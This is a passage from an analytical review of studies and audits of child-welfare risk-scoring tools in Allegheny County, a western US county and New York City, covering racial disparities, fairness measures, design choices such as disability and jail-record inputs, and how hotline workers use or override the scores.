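Rittenhouse and colleagues also estimated the gap separately for each year. Across all referrals, the gap fell sharply when the tool was introduced and then partly returned. Among high-risk referrals, the reduction lasted. A plausible explanation is that screeners gradually paid less attention to a number they were free to ignore, but still needed a supervisor's approval to close a referral flagged as high-risk. The quarterly estimates are too noisy to show when the change began. They are also hard to interpret because the gap was unusually small in the baseline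 quarter.

The yearly estimates show no steady narrowing before 2016, which partly addresses the worry about trends. Rittenhouse and colleagues also write that, as far as they know, the launch did not coincide with other changes to the county's screening or investigations. But Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince list several that came with the tool's full introduction. Previously, staff had to visit any household with a child under seven before closing a referral. The new rule covered only children under four, but added families with four or more referrals in two years and no investigation. Screeners, who had mainly gathered information for supervisors, also took on a larger part in recommending decisions. The rule about repeated referrals could have changed decisions about high-scoring families even if nobody had looked at a score.

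The two studies also differ on whether screeners became more alike. Rittenhouse and colleagues calculated the racial gap for each of 29 screeners and found much less variation after the launch. The county's evaluators found no significant change in consistency among the 11 screeners who had handled at least 350 referrals in each period, but they warn that they had too few cases to detect one. The group of 29 included anyone with at least 20 calls in each period, and a screener with so few calls can show a large gap by chance.

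Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan helped build the tool, so they have a stake in the results. They still work with the county on other projects and disclose interests in a data-analytics consulting company. These ties are a reason for someone else to repeat the analysis, particularly where a finding depends on how the researchers define an error. They don't make the results wrong, and publishing the disclosure is good practice.

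### Removals, with abuse referrals as a comparison

A score can affect removals only indirectly, by changing which families an investigator visits. To separate the tool's effect from other changes at the time, Rittenhouse and colleagues also compare neglect referrals with abuse referrals, which the county must investigate whatever the score. If the racial gap in removals had shrunk equally for both, the cause would probably have been something other than the tool.

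The table gives the change in the share of referrals that led to a child's removal within three months. It uses the study's unadjusted estimates for 2015 to 2019:

| | White referrals | Black referrals | Change in the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neglect (staff consult the score) | +0.5 points | −1.4 points | −1.9 points |
| Abuse (score plays no part) | +0.5 points | +0.3 points | −0.2 points |

The two changes in the gap differ by about 1.6 points, or 1.7 after adjustments, which is nearly half of the original 3.5-point gap. This result is less certain than the one for investigations. It is significant only at the 10 percent level, and its 95 percent confidence interval runs from a reduction of about 3.5 points to no change.

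Abuse referrals are not a perfect comparison. The share with no confirmed allegation rose from 79 to 88 percent for White families and from 76 to 87 percent for Black families over the same years, so something about these referrals or their investigation was changing. The increase was similar for both races, which makes this less of a problem. But the method would still give a wrong result if the county had changed how it handled neglect among Black families for some unrelated reason.

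### Equal risk, unequal treatment

To separate unwarranted disparity from differences in risk, Rittenhouse and colleagues use a measure developed by the economists Baron, Doyle, Emanuel and Hull. It compares how staff treat Black and White children who have the same potential for maltreatment if left at home.

In a hypothetical group of 100 Black children and 100 White children, 20 of the Black children and 10 of the White children would come to harm if nobody intervened. Staff investigate 80 percent of the endangered children in each group. They also investigate 50 percent of the safe Black children and 40 percent of the safe White children. In total, they investigate 56 Black children and 44 White children, a gap of 12 percentage points.

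To find the unwarranted part, take the gap among endangered children and the gap among safe children, and weight each by how common such children are. If *μ* is the share of all children who are endangered, the formula is:

unwarranted disparity = *μ* × (gap among endangered children) + (1 − *μ*) × (gap among safe children)

Here *μ* is 15 percent, so the result is 0.15 × 0 + 0.85 × 10, or 8.5 points. The remaining 3.5 points reflect the difference in risk.

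Selective labels are a problem here too, because no record shows how the investigated children would have fared without an investigation. Where calls reach screeners at random, researchers can estimate this by comparing strict screeners with lenient ones. Calls in Allegheny don't appear to be assigned at random, so Rittenhouse and colleagues calculate a range of possible answers. They estimate that the unwarranted disparity was between about 9 and 10 points before the tool and between 6 and 7 points after it, so most of the disparity remained.

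Removal is again the proxy for harm. A child counts as having the potential for maltreatment if staff leave the child at home and a removal follows within six months. If officials are quicker to remove Black children, this measure will exaggerate how many Black children were in danger and so understate how unfairly screeners treated them. Baron and his co-authors instead used a new investigation within six months as their measure, which has a similar weakness. Rittenhouse and colleagues report similar results with that measure.

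Call screeners account for only part of the wider racial disparity. In Michigan, according to Rittenhouse and colleagues' summary, Baron and his co-authors found that calls about Black children were 55 percent more likely to lead to foster care than calls about White children with the same potential for maltreatment. They attributed up to 19 percent of this difference to screeners. A hotline tool can't change most of the rest, which arises from what investigators and others do later, and it can't change who gets reported.

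### Counting mistakes before and after

A smaller gap could still leave children worse off, for example if staff stopped investigating Black families who needed help, so Rittenhouse and colleagues counted mistakes. They treat a closed referral as a false negative if a child on it enters foster care within six months. A false positive is, in one measure, an investigation with no removal within six months and, in another, an investigation that confirms none of the allegations.

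| Per 100 neglect referrals | White, before | White, after | Black, before | Black, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed, then a removal | 1.5 | 1.2 | 3.0 | 2.7 |
| Investigated, no removal | 37.0 | 35.6 | 42.8 | 41.2 |
| Investigated, nothing confirmed | 21.7 | 17.8 | 24.8 | 20.2 |

All three kinds of mistake became less common for both groups, and the researchers conclude that the tool made Black and White children better off. How far the figures support this depends on what they are percentages of. The numbers in the second row fit only as shares of all referrals, including the ones that staff closed. If they were shares of investigations, they would be close to 90, because about nine in ten investigations had not led to a removal after three months.

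On that definition, an agency can lower its false-positive rate simply by investigating fewer families, even if it picks them at random. The study's other figures imply that staff investigated about 51 percent of Black referrals before the tool and 47 percent after it, compared with 40 and 39 percent of White referrals. Dividing by these rates gives the approximate share of investigations that were mistaken:

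| Share of investigations | White, before | White, after | Black, before | Black, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No removal | 93% | 91% | 84% | 88% |
| Nothing confirmed | 54% | 45% | 49% | 43% |

Investigations of White families became somewhat better targeted, whether measured by confirmed allegations or by removals. For Black families, more investigations confirmed an allegation, but fewer ended in removal. Screeners may have become worse at identifying the Black children in most danger, or investigators and courts may have stopped removing some children who could safely stay at home. The first change would harm families and the second would help them, but a measure that treats every removal as correct can't distinguish between them.

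The result for false negatives is more reliable. The share of closed Black referrals that preceded a removal fell from about 6 percent to about 5 percent after the launch, even though staff closed more Black referrals. If staff had chosen no better than before, the additional closures should have produced more missed cases. However, the study has no comparison group for this result because staff never close abuse referrals.

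The pattern also varied with the score. Among high-risk referrals, staff missed fewer children but carried out more investigations that did not lead to removal, as one would expect from a default that sends more high-scoring families for investigation. Among other referrals, investigations without a removal became less common and misses hardly changed. Rittenhouse and colleagues argue that the benefit of missing fewer children probably outweighs the harm of extra investigations, because leaving a child in a dangerous home is worse than an unnecessary visit and some of the visited families get useful services. That judgment is reasonable for the worst cases, but the researchers did not measure how the visits affected the families.

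### The county's two evaluations

Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince used a different measure of accuracy in 2019, counting an investigation as accurate if the county took further action, such as opening a case, or if somebody reported the child again within 60 days. The share of investigations that met this definition rose from 42.9 to 46.6 percent after the county began using scores.

The researchers also used an interrupted time series, which separates a sudden jump from a gradual trend by fitting one line to the monthly figures before a change and another to those after it. Accuracy jumped by about 10 points when the tool came fully into use, then declined by roughly half a point a month. Averaged over the whole period and adjusted for the kinds of families involved, the improvement was 2.9 points. It was 6.5 points for White children, and there was no improvement for Black children.

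The evaluators counted closing a referral as accurate if nobody reported the child again within 60 days. The share of closures that were accurate fell from 85.0 to 84.3 percent, a difference small enough to be chance. The evaluators estimate that each month the county correctly investigated about 24 more children, nearly all of them White, and wrongly closed the referrals of about 11 more. Overall, they conclude that the tool had "a modest positive effect" on some screening outcomes.

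*Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool for Allegheny County*, Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince's 2023 follow-up, covers a later version of the tool. It compares referrals made from October 2019 to October 2020 with referrals made before the first version was introduced. The share of neglect cases that staff screened in rose by about 2 percentage points, almost entirely because they investigated more families with a high-risk notice. The chance of a removal within 180 days of an investigation fell by 2.7 percentage points.

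Removals also fell in abuse cases, by 1.5 points. They were less common there to begin with, so both falls were one-third in proportional terms. Subtracting one fall from the other in percentage points leaves a reduction of 1.2 points that might be due to the tool, while comparing the proportions shows no difference. The difference-in-differences result therefore depends on the scale, and there is no obvious reason to prefer one scale here.

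The chance that the county would investigate a child again and open a case within 180 days of a closed neglect referral fell by 2.7 percentage points, or 41 percent. No similar drop followed abuse investigations. The racial gap in removals after neglect investigations also disappeared. The removal rate fell from 7.3 to 5.9 percent for White children and from 8.7 to 5.0 percent for Black children.

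However, more than three years separate the two periods, and the COVID-19 pandemic began in the middle of the second one. Schools, a major source of reports, closed their classrooms. The evaluators adjusted for the pandemic but doubt that any adjustment could capture its full effect. They also say they can't separate the tool's effect from that of the policies that came with it. The 2023 results are therefore weak evidence about the score itself, but better evidence that the county's whole approach, including the score, did not lead to an obvious rise in missed cases.

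### Did the gap close by drawing in White families?

Critics accept that the disparity fell but object to how it happened. The National Coalition for Child Protection Reform, an advocacy group whose board includes Dorothy Roberts, argues that Allegheny reduced disparity "in the worst possible way", by drawing more White families into the system. In its view, a fair agency would treat Black families more like White ones.

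Overall, the gap in investigation rates between Black and White families narrowed because staff investigated a smaller share of Black families. In the county's 2019 data, the screen-in rate fell by 2.8 percentage points for Black children and by 0.8 for White children. In Rittenhouse and colleagues' data, which cover a longer period, it fell by 4 points for Black referrals and by less than 1 for White ones.

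By contrast, staff became more likely to investigate high-risk referrals. The racial gap in this group narrowed by 6 points, so the increase must have been larger for White families, as the critics say.

They are also largely right about what followed an investigation. The 2019 evaluation gives the share of children investigated and the share of those investigations that led to further action or a new report. Multiplying the two gives a rough figure for all referred children:

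| Investigated, with further action or a new report | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| White children | 17% | 20% |
| Black children | 25% | 24% |

The gap at this stage narrowed from about 8 points to 4. More than two-thirds of the narrowing came from the increase among White children.

Whether this is a bad result depends on whether those White children needed help. Rittenhouse and colleagues cite several studies suggesting that doctors are more likely to overlook abuse when a child is White. If hotline staff had been making the same mistake, a tool that corrected it would draw in more White families and protect their children. Missed cases fell by 22 percent among White referrals and 11 percent among Black ones, which fits this explanation. But the records cover only what officials did, so the same figures could also reflect needless intervention.

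NCCPR raises a good objection to the claim that accuracy improved. Investigators don't see a family's score, but they know the tool exists and probably helped to send them, which might make them more reluctant to report that nothing is wrong. If so, the rise in "accurate" investigations would partly reflect this caution. But caution is unlikely to explain the whole increase, because it would have to apply mainly to White families to explain the 2019 results.

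The group also says the tool drew more children into investigations, because the share of children investigated had been falling before the launch and then stopped falling. The evaluation reports the same change in trend, but the average rate was lower after the launch (46 percent) than before it (48 percent). The group's claim therefore assumes that the rate would have kept falling without the tool.

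NCCPR notes that removals rose from about 1,000 in a typical year to 1,200 in 2017, then fell to 1,019 in 2018. It doesn't claim to know that the tool caused the increase. The number of referred children was rising at about the same rate, which could explain much of the increase even if staff treated each family as they had before.

### A county where only morning teams could see the score

In *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*, Haim and Vaithianathan (2026) examine a large county in the western United States that introduced a score in December 2021. Teams meet for an hour in the morning or afternoon and discuss up to four referrals. They can close a referral, send it for a formal investigation, or choose a less intrusive family assessment. Because of a technical limit in the county's system, only the morning teams could see scores, which gave researchers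 another way to study the tool's effects.

Such an accident is called a natural experiment, since it sorts people into groups much as a researcher might. It needs the same four cells as before, and here two of them are missing:

| Share of referrals screened in | Before the score | After the score |
|---|---|---|
| Morning teams | Unknown | 48% |
| Afternoon teams | Unknown | 37% |

The score changed nothing if morning teams already screened in 11 points more than afternoon teams before the launch, but it reduced investigations by 4 points if the earlier difference was 15. The county's timestamps from that period were too unreliable to show which session had handled a referral. The paper's abstract describes a difference-in-differences design, but according to its discussion of limitations, this problem made such an estimate impossible.

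Haim and Vaithianathan instead adjust for the supervisor, the date and the type of referral, and use earlier referrals without knowing whether they came from a morning or afternoon session. This approach helps only if morning and afternoon cases were otherwise alike. Average scores were similar, but afternoon teams saw more reports from medical staff, more allegations of emotional abuse and slightly more Black children.

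The reported effects are small, and the paper is inconsistent about their direction. According to the abstract, access to the score reduced investigations of low-risk families, but a passage in the results says that low-risk screen-ins increased. The regression tables support the abstract. Among families in the two lowest risk categories, access to the score was associated with a screen-in rate about 4 to 6 percentage points lower, though the estimate for the lowest category is no longer statistically significant after all adjustments.

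The abstract also says that effects did not extend to higher-risk families. Yet in the fully adjusted model, the screen-in rate for the "high" category was nearly 5 points higher with access to the score. That change differs significantly from the change in the lowest category. If the comparison is sound, teams moved some attention from low-scoring to high-scoring families, which is more than the paper claims.

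The evidence that the score moved families to the less intrusive assessment is weaker. It comes from comparing teams that chose to open the tool with teams that did not, and a team might open it because a case already seemed difficult. When teams were compared only by whether they had access to the tool, assignments to the less intrusive assessment fell by 3 to 5 points among the lowest-risk families.

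The same problem affects the results on children's outcomes. Where teams used the tool, 0.36 percent of children were removed within 75 days, compared with 0.13 percent elsewhere. One table shows more repeat reports over two years when teams used the score, and another shows fewer. These figures can't establish whether the tool made anyone safer.

The researchers also tested whether the coloured labels beside the score affected how cases were treated. They used a regression discontinuity, which compares cases just below a cutoff with cases just above it. Two families with almost the same predicted risk might get an orange "high" label and a red "very high" one, so any sudden difference in treatment would probably come from the label. Crossing from orange to red was associated with more investigations, and more formal ones. Most of the other cutoffs had no visible effect. The comparison is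 rough because it includes cases up to 0.10 from a cutoff on the probability scale, and the cutoffs are only 0.15 to 0.18 apart.

Any effects the score had came mostly in the first months, even though teams opened the tool more often over time. Staff may have learned from it or learned to disregard it. The model may also have become less accurate after the pandemic. In Allegheny, too, the overall effect on the racial gap faded, but the effect among high-risk referrals lasted. The western county had no default like Allegheny's high-risk notice. Haim and Vaithianathan suggest that agencies consider adding one and having teams give reasons when they override it. Their evidence shows that an optional score may have little lasting influence, but not that adding a default would be better for children.

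Vaithianathan works at the centre that developed Douglas County's tool, and the western county's model closely resembles that tool and Allegheny's. The paper's modest conclusions and its account of the missing data make it more credible, but it is not an independent evaluation.

### Results from many counties

Studies of several agencies are less affected by other changes in any one place. Haim and Vaithianathan summarise two. In 2024, Martin Eiermann analysed combined data from 121 counties and found no clear reduction in later maltreatment assessments. Racial gaps narrowed, but intervention in poor families' lives may have increased. In 2022, Parker and colleagues found that some counties within a single state began investigating more poor families after adopting a model, while disparities fell in others.

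These findings make it harder to assume that other agencies will repeat Allegheny's experience. They also raise the possibility that a tool could narrow the gap between Black and White families while directing more attention to poor families of both races, which a study of race alone would miss. Neither study tests hotline screening, however, because the agencies used their models after staff had accepted a referral, to decide which open investigations needed closer attention. A score at that stage can't spare a family the first visit.

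## What outside audits found about bias and design

Before-and-after studies measure the decisions of a county's staff, who can weaken or strengthen a score's effect. To learn whether a model is itself biased, researchers must examine its inputs, its calculations and how the software displays the result. They must also choose a definition of bias, because a score can pass one reasonable test and fail another.

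### When two tests of fairness disagree

Suppose a hotline takes calls about 100 children from each of two groups, and a model gives every child a high or a low score. In both groups, 40 percent of the children with a high score later enter foster care, and so do 10 percent of those with a low score. The score is therefore calibrated, since it means the same thing whichever group a child belongs to. But Group A has 60 high scores and Group B has 20:

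| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| High score, enters foster care | 24 | 8 |
| High score, stays at home | 36 | 12 |
| Low score, enters foster care | 4 | 8 |
| Low score, stays at home | 36 | 72 |
| Base rate (share entering foster care) | 28% | 16% |
| False-positive rate | 36 of 72, or 50% | 12 of 84, or 14% |
| False-negative rate | 4 of 28, or 14% | 8 of 16, or 50% |

Among children who stay at home, half of those in Group A have a high score, compared with one in seven in Group B. Parents in Group A could reasonably call that bias. The agency could reasonably answer that a high score means the same 40 percent chance of removal in both groups. Group B also has a complaint, because half of its children who enter foster care do not have a high score.

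Let *p* be a group's base rate, *v* the share of its high-scoring children who enter foster care, and *s* the share of its children entering foster care who had a high score. Then:

false-positive rate = [*p* / (1 − *p*)] × [(1 − *v*) / *v*] × *s*

For Group A, this is (0.28/0.72) × (0.6/0.4) × (24/28), or 50 percent. If two groups have different base rates, a model with the same *v* and *s* for both must give them different false-positive rates. The only useful exception is a model that never flags a child wrongly, and no real model comes close to that.

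The agency could equalize the false-positive rates by ignoring 43 of Group A's 60 high scores at random. Both rates would then be about 14 percent, but the agency would flag only about 7 of the 28 Group A children who enter foster care, instead of 24. Someone has to make a value judgment about which errors matter more.

The base rates are also open to question because they measure removals, not harm. If courts remove children from Group A more readily, a score could be perfectly calibrated to removal and still overstate the danger in that group.

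### How Allegheny's design choices affect the score

The main outside audit of the AFST's design is *The Devil is in the Details*, which researchers at the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a civil-rights organisation, carried out with the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, a nonprofit. The ACLU criticises these tools, but the audit uses the county's own records and mostly the developers' own measures of performance.

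The county gave the auditors de-identified referrals from 2010 to 2014, with about 800 facts on each. These were nearly the same records the developers had used for the second version. The county also supplied three months of live data from early 2021 and the weights for several versions of the model. The auditors concentrated on the model running in July 2021, a light update of the second version. The county has since moved to a third version, which the auditors couldn't test in the same way, though they believe it keeps several of the same design choices.

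Outside auditors argue that choices which look technical are policy choices. In a footnote to their 2017 report, the developers called the cutoff for keeping a variable in the first model "rather arbitrary" and said they had found it by trial and error. That cutoff could decide whether a parent's diagnosis counted against her. The developers also left criminal history and location out of the Los Angeles tool because of concerns about racial bias, but went on using such data around Pittsburgh, according to the Associated Press' *Here's how an AI tool may flag parents with disabilities*.

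To test the choice of variables, the auditors left out one group of records at a time, rebuilt the model by the developers' method and measured its AUC again. The AUC fell from 0.739 to 0.737 without juvenile probation records, and by the same amount without the variables showing whether somebody had *ever* been in the county jail, on juvenile probation or eligible for public benefits. A fall of 0.002 means that the model would put about two more of every 1,000 pairs of children in the wrong order. Leaving out behavioural health records made a similarly small difference, and leaving out all of these records together lowered the AUC by less than 0.01.

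These records are more common in Black households, which the auditors define as referrals on which the data list at least one person as Black:

| Someone on the referral has ever had | Black households | Other households |
|---|---|---|
| A juvenile probation record | 27% | 9% |
| A stay in the county jail | 65% | 40% |
| Eligibility for public benefits | 97% | 80% |

A jail stay counts even if it never led to a conviction, and nothing a parent does later can remove it. The benefits variables look especially hard to defend, since a fact that is true of almost everyone is little help in distinguishing dangerous homes from safe ones.

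The developers had already accepted a small loss of accuracy to get a simpler model. When they set the strength of LASSO's penalty, they chose the largest value that kept the AUC within one standard error of the best result. The county could accept a similar loss to avoid holding old records against families for life. An AUC difference of two pairs in a thousand is a weak basis for objecting that those pairs may include a child in danger.

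Removing the "ever" variables would do little on its own to narrow the racial gap. On referrals that list five or more people, the model would have recommended investigating 47.4 percent of Black households and 30 percent of others, a gap of 17.4 percentage points. Without those variables, the gap was still 15.6 points, evidently because the remaining variables carry much of the same information. The change matters more to the families with the records. Without the juvenile probation data, the share of affected households labeled high-risk fell by more than 10 percent.

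### One number for a whole household

The auditors also examined how the software converts probabilities into the score that screeners see. In a 2018 paper, Vaithianathan and colleagues called the choice of twenty bands "not a principled decision". The developers set the bands using referrals from 2010 to 2014, so a score of 20 in 2021 meant that a child's estimated risk was comparable to that of the riskiest 5 percent of children referred at least seven years earlier.

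When children were scored individually, Black children and others received most scores about equally often, except for 1 and 20. But after the auditors applied the county's rule, which uses the highest score in the household, the high-risk notice covered 33 percent of Black households and 20 percent of others.

Giving each household the highest score among its children raises scores for larger families. If every child had a 15 percent chance of scoring 18 or more, and siblings' scores were unrelated, a family with three children would have a 39 percent chance of a high score (1 − 0.85³). Siblings share many records, so the real effect is smaller. Family size doesn't explain the racial gap, because Black households scored higher on average than other households with the same number of children.

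The county has a good reason to look beyond the child named in the call. Its staff had to assess every child on a referral long before the tool existed, and its documents call labelling one child the alleged victim "somewhat arbitrary". In the invented referral, the baby may be in more danger than the brother whose dirty clothes the teacher noticed. But the software could show a score for each child, so the screener would know that the 18 belonged to the baby and the 9 to the boy. That would be more useful than a notice about the whole family.

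The developers had reported accuracy child by child, although the county uses one result per household. The auditors tried six combinations of scores and outcomes, and the developers' approach often gave the best results. When the auditors used measures closer to the county's practice, they sometimes found a lower AUC, more false positives and larger racial differences.

The auditors also used the cross-AUC, which measures how often a child from one group who entered foster care ranks above a child from the other group who didn't. On this measure, the tool performed significantly worse for Black people. But different base rates can produce that result even when a score is calibrated. In the invented table, counting ties as half, a Group A child who enters foster care outranks a Group B child who stays at home 86 times in 100. The reverse comparison gives 50 in 100, the same as guessing. So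 the cross-AUC result doesn't establish that the model estimates Black children's risk less accurately. The auditors decline to use any of these measures to call the tool fair or unfair.

The auditors asked the county for comment in January and February 2023 but had received none by publication. The county's spokesman also didn't respond when the Associated Press asked about the criticism. In April 2024, the Allegheny County Department of Human Services published a review of research on the tool. The review omits the audit and relies on studies that found smaller racial gaps after the launch. Those studies are relevant to whether the tool made decisions worse, but not to why the county needs decades-old jail records or a single score per household.

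### Disability and public services as inputs

The first and third versions of the AFST include particular behavioural health diagnoses, some of which count as disabilities under US law. The first also used Supplemental Security Income, a federal benefit for people with disabilities. The version that the ACLU tested gave weight to whether the alleged victim had any behavioural health record, whether the alleged perpetrator had one, and how recently a parent with such a record had used behavioural health services.

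The auditors compared people in the data who were identical on every variable except the alleged perpetrator's behavioural health record. Those with the record scored 0 to 3 points higher. Three points can raise a child's score from 15 to 18, which is enough to trigger the high-risk notice. The record exists only because someone used a public service, such as a county clinic.

The county told the Associated Press that it counts the disability benefit partly because children with disabilities are more likely to suffer abuse or neglect. That reason applies only to a child's disability, not a parent's. About parents, the county said that disability data can be "predictive of the outcomes" and that parents with disabilities may need extra support.

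The tools predict removal. Traci LaLiberte, an expert on disability and child welfare at the University of Minnesota, told the Associated Press that people with disabilities are overrepresented in the system but that there is no evidence they harm their children at higher rates. A 2012 federal report found that parents with psychiatric or intellectual disabilities lost custody as much as 80 percent of the time. If officials and courts are too quick to separate these families, disability will predict removal without predicting harm. Robyn Powell and Sarah Lorr, two disability-law scholars quoted in the ABA Journal's *Does artificial intelligence discriminate in child neglect case assessments?*, also attribute the problem to the combination of the tools' inputs and the risk they predict.

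The Associated Press also described the case of Lauren and Andrew Hackney, a Pittsburgh-area couple with developmental disabilities. They took their baby daughter to the hospital when she stopped drinking from her bottle and became dehydrated. Officials placed her in foster care. Doctors later diagnosed a disorder that can disrupt her sense of taste. The Hackneys suspect that the AFST singled them out, but the county won't disclose the score. A hospital report about a malnourished baby might well have led to an investigation without any model, so the case can't show that the tool caused the removal.

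The Hackneys' lawyer filed a federal civil-rights complaint in October 2022. On 31 January, Fortune (2023) reported on the US Justice Department's interest in the tool. The county said it had not heard from the department and knew of no concerns about the disability variables from past research or community feedback. The ACLU had sent its request for comment eight days earlier. By March, the Associated Press reported that the department was investigating possible discrimination and planned to interview the family.

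The Justice Department does not appear to have published a finding about the Allegheny tool, though it does publish such findings. In 2024, it announced that Arizona's child-welfare agency had discriminated against people with disabilities, and said that the concerns about one mother rested on "stereotypes and speculation". The lack of a published finding on Allegheny does not clear the tool or count as evidence against it.

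### What the score would have decided alone

*How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) compares the decisions Allegheny's workers made with access to the screening tool against those the software would have made alone. It covers neglect referrals from August 2016 to May 2018. Under the hypothetical software-only rule, a referral would be investigated if its highest score was 15 or more and closed otherwise.

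In April 2022, the county told the researchers that their data contained errors in the numbers identifying children, and that it had a better way to exclude families with open cases. Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"*, repeated the work with new data from the county:

| Share of children investigated | Black | White | Gap in points |
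|---|---|---|---|
| Score alone, original data | 71.0% | 51.0% | 20.0 |
| Workers with the score, original data | 61.8% | 52.8% | 9.0 |
| Score alone, new data | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |
| Workers with the score, new data | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |

Either way, the workers' gap was less than half as large as the gap the score would have produced alone.

The size of the difference depends on the cutoff, but its direction looks solid. Cheng and colleagues chose 15 partly because it would have led to about as many investigations as the workers carried out. In the new data, that cutoff would lead to investigations of about 59 percent of Black and White children, compared with about 47 percent under the workers. At a stricter cutoff, covering only the referrals that the county marked for mandatory investigation, the gap is 11.7 points, still larger than the workers'. The Associated Press' *An algorithm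 that screens for child neglect raises concerns* cites another study in which using the score would have led to investigations of about as many families as the workers investigated, including two-thirds of Black children and about half of all the others.

However, it applies to the first version of the tool, which also predicted new referrals, a target the county later dropped. The ACLU's figures of 33 and 20 percent suggest that a gap remained in the later version, although they count households instead of children. A software fault also gave workers wrong scores on some referrals until December 2017. The comparison uses the corrected scores, so in some cases where workers appear to have disagreed with the score, they had seen a different one.

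The invented table shows that a calibrated score will flag more children in a group with more removals. A gap in investigation rates therefore isn't proof of bias, but it does show which group the score makes more likely to be investigated.

The county called the research "hypothetical" and said that workers can always override the tool. City Journal, the magazine of the free-market Manhattan Institute, called it a "strange comparison" because officials never use the AFST without human input. They are right that no family experienced the imaginary rule, so the study can't tell us whether the real tool harmed Black families. But the software already sets the default for the highest-scoring referrals, and the comparison is useful for showing what a county would risk if it cut staff and relied more on the score, as some critics fear.

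City Journal also questions judging a predictive tool on anything except accuracy, and quotes the researchers' statement that the score alone was more accurate than the workers. Cheng and colleagues counted an investigation as correct if the child entered foster care within two years or somebody reported the child again within two months, and a closure as correct if neither happened. In the original data, the score alone was right for 51.0 percent of children and the workers for 46.5 percent, but in the new data, the score was right for 48.4 percent and the workers for 50.4 percent. Stapleton and colleagues now think the data can't show which is more accurate.

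### New York City's model

New York City's Administration for Children's Services (ACS) uses a model later, once an investigation is under way. The Markup's *The NYC Algorithm Deciding Which Families Are Under Watch for Child Abuse* (2025) describes the model using an internal audit that the outlet obtained through a public-records request. Since 2018, the model has estimated the chance that a child will suffer severe harm. ACS can give only 200 or 300 cases a month an extra review and uses the score to choose them. In a review, a senior specialist may tell investigators to interview more relatives and other contacts, consult lawyers or clinical experts, or refer the family to services.

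Severe harm is a better target than removal because it is much closer to what the agency is trying to prevent, but it is also rare. The internal audit acknowledges that the model's predictions about hundreds of cases "are more likely to be incorrect than correct". Such errors may be acceptable if a specialist only rereads a file, but they are harder to accept if the review leads to more visits and more questions at a child's school.

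The model's 279 variables include the family's borough and community district, the mother's age, the number and ages of the siblings, the caretaker's physical and mental health, and any earlier injuries to a child. Defector's *New York's Use Of AI For Family Policing* (2026) also lists the state of the home, the family's "financial resource management", and whether a parent suffered abuse as a child. Race is not an input, but according to the internal audit, some variables, such as geography, may partly stand in for it.

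The number and length of calls about a child also affect the family's score. People in New York report Black families at seven times the rate of White families, according to The Markup. Jasmine Mitchell, a mother in Brooklyn, was investigated twice over reports that ACS found baseless. She blames an ex-boyfriend and a disgruntled business partner for the reports. Calls like those can raise a family's score even when investigators find nothing wrong.

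The developers built the model from 2013 and 2014 case data, which the internal audit says probably contain "some implicit and systemic biases". The audit also found that the model identified past cases of harm better than the agency's earlier criteria, such as a child under one year old or a caretaker who abused drugs or alcohol. Defector reports that the audit found substantial variation between racial and ethnic groups, which ACS attributes partly to real differences and partly to bias.

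ACS spokesperson Marisa Kaufman told The Markup that no predictive tool is entirely free from bias and that staff make all the decisions about families. She said the agency checks whether the model performs similarly for all racial groups and whether it makes similar predictions for children with similar histories. These are sensible checks, but a model could pass both and still have very different false-positive rates across racial groups. The second check can also miss bias in the histories themselves. If neighbours and teachers report Black families more readily, two equally safe children will have different histories, and the model can score them differently and still pass.

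*Biomedical Surveillance in the Child Welfare System* (Washington, 2025) examines where the health information comes from. Ashleigh Washington, a doctoral researcher at the City University of New York, interviewed 13 Black parents and read more than 1,300 pages of public records. Some parents had signed medical releases in an emergency room or in a hospital bed after giving birth. One new mother signed because she wanted the caseworkers "out of my life", which is hardly free consent even to the release.

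Washington also describes a second ACS model, which predicts repeated maltreatment and helps staff judge whether a family is ready to leave the agency's support services. At least 70 of its inputs come from a caseworker's assessment of the family, and at least 21 record enrolments in therapy programmes, so parents who accept help add to the data used to judge them. Washington gives the training years for both models as 2009 to 2017. The Markup gives different dates, possibly because the two sources describe different versions. The interviews are good evidence of how ACS collects information, but the parents couldn't see their scores, so they couldn't know what the models had changed.

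ACS has kept adding models. Washington (2026), in *Calculated Risks*, counted five, including one that prioritises families for housing. Several parents said an ACS flag had moved them up the queue for public housing, so being flagged can help a family. By August 2026, Defector counted six, and said the city's yearly disclosures give little detail about the models' data or use.

ACS hasn't studied whether the extra reviews change what happens to children, including whether they lead to removals. Kaufman said an experiment to test this wasn't feasible, but the trials in Colorado and Pennsylvania suggest that it is. New York could also study the effect without assigning reviews at random. Because ACS selects cases above a certain level of risk, researchers could compare families just above the cutoff with families just below it.

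## How workers use and override the scores

When critics warn that a score could harm a family, agencies such as those in Allegheny County and New York City reply that a person makes the decision. Because the family is absent, the worker who sees the score may be the only person who can notice an error before the agency acts on it.

Researchers worry about two opposite habits. Automation bias is the tendency to follow software even when available information shows it is wrong. It leads to errors of omission, in which people miss a problem because the software didn't flag it, and errors of commission, in which they act on a false alarm. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to disregard software after seeing it make mistakes, even when it is more accurate than the person using it. At the hotline, automation bias could send an investigator to a safe family because of a mistaken score of 19, and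 algorithm aversion could lead staff to dismiss a correct one.

### When the screen showed the wrong score

A software fault in Allegheny showed hotline workers false scores about real children, which researchers could hardly have got permission to do deliberately. From the tool's launch in August 2016 until December 2017, the live system often returned a zero where a family's records contained a count or a "yes", so a mother with three earlier referrals could appear to have none. For about the first four months, the tool also gave newborns a score of 0.

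In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) used the fault to study what staff do when a score is wrong. A fuller analysis with the same title, listed under Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, adds regressions and uses a different sample, so the percentages in the two versions don't match.

Both versions compare the score on the screen with the score that the same model gives when its inputs come from correctly retrieved records. This reconstruction isn't perfect. Some records change as a case develops, for instance when staff learn that the alleged perpetrator was somebody else, so the recalculated score can include information that nobody had during the call. The fuller analysis covers 10,946 referrals that staff were free to investigate or close:

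| Score on the screen | Referrals | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Too low | 5,836 | 53% |
| Correct | 2,458 | 22% |
| Too high | 2,652 | 24% |

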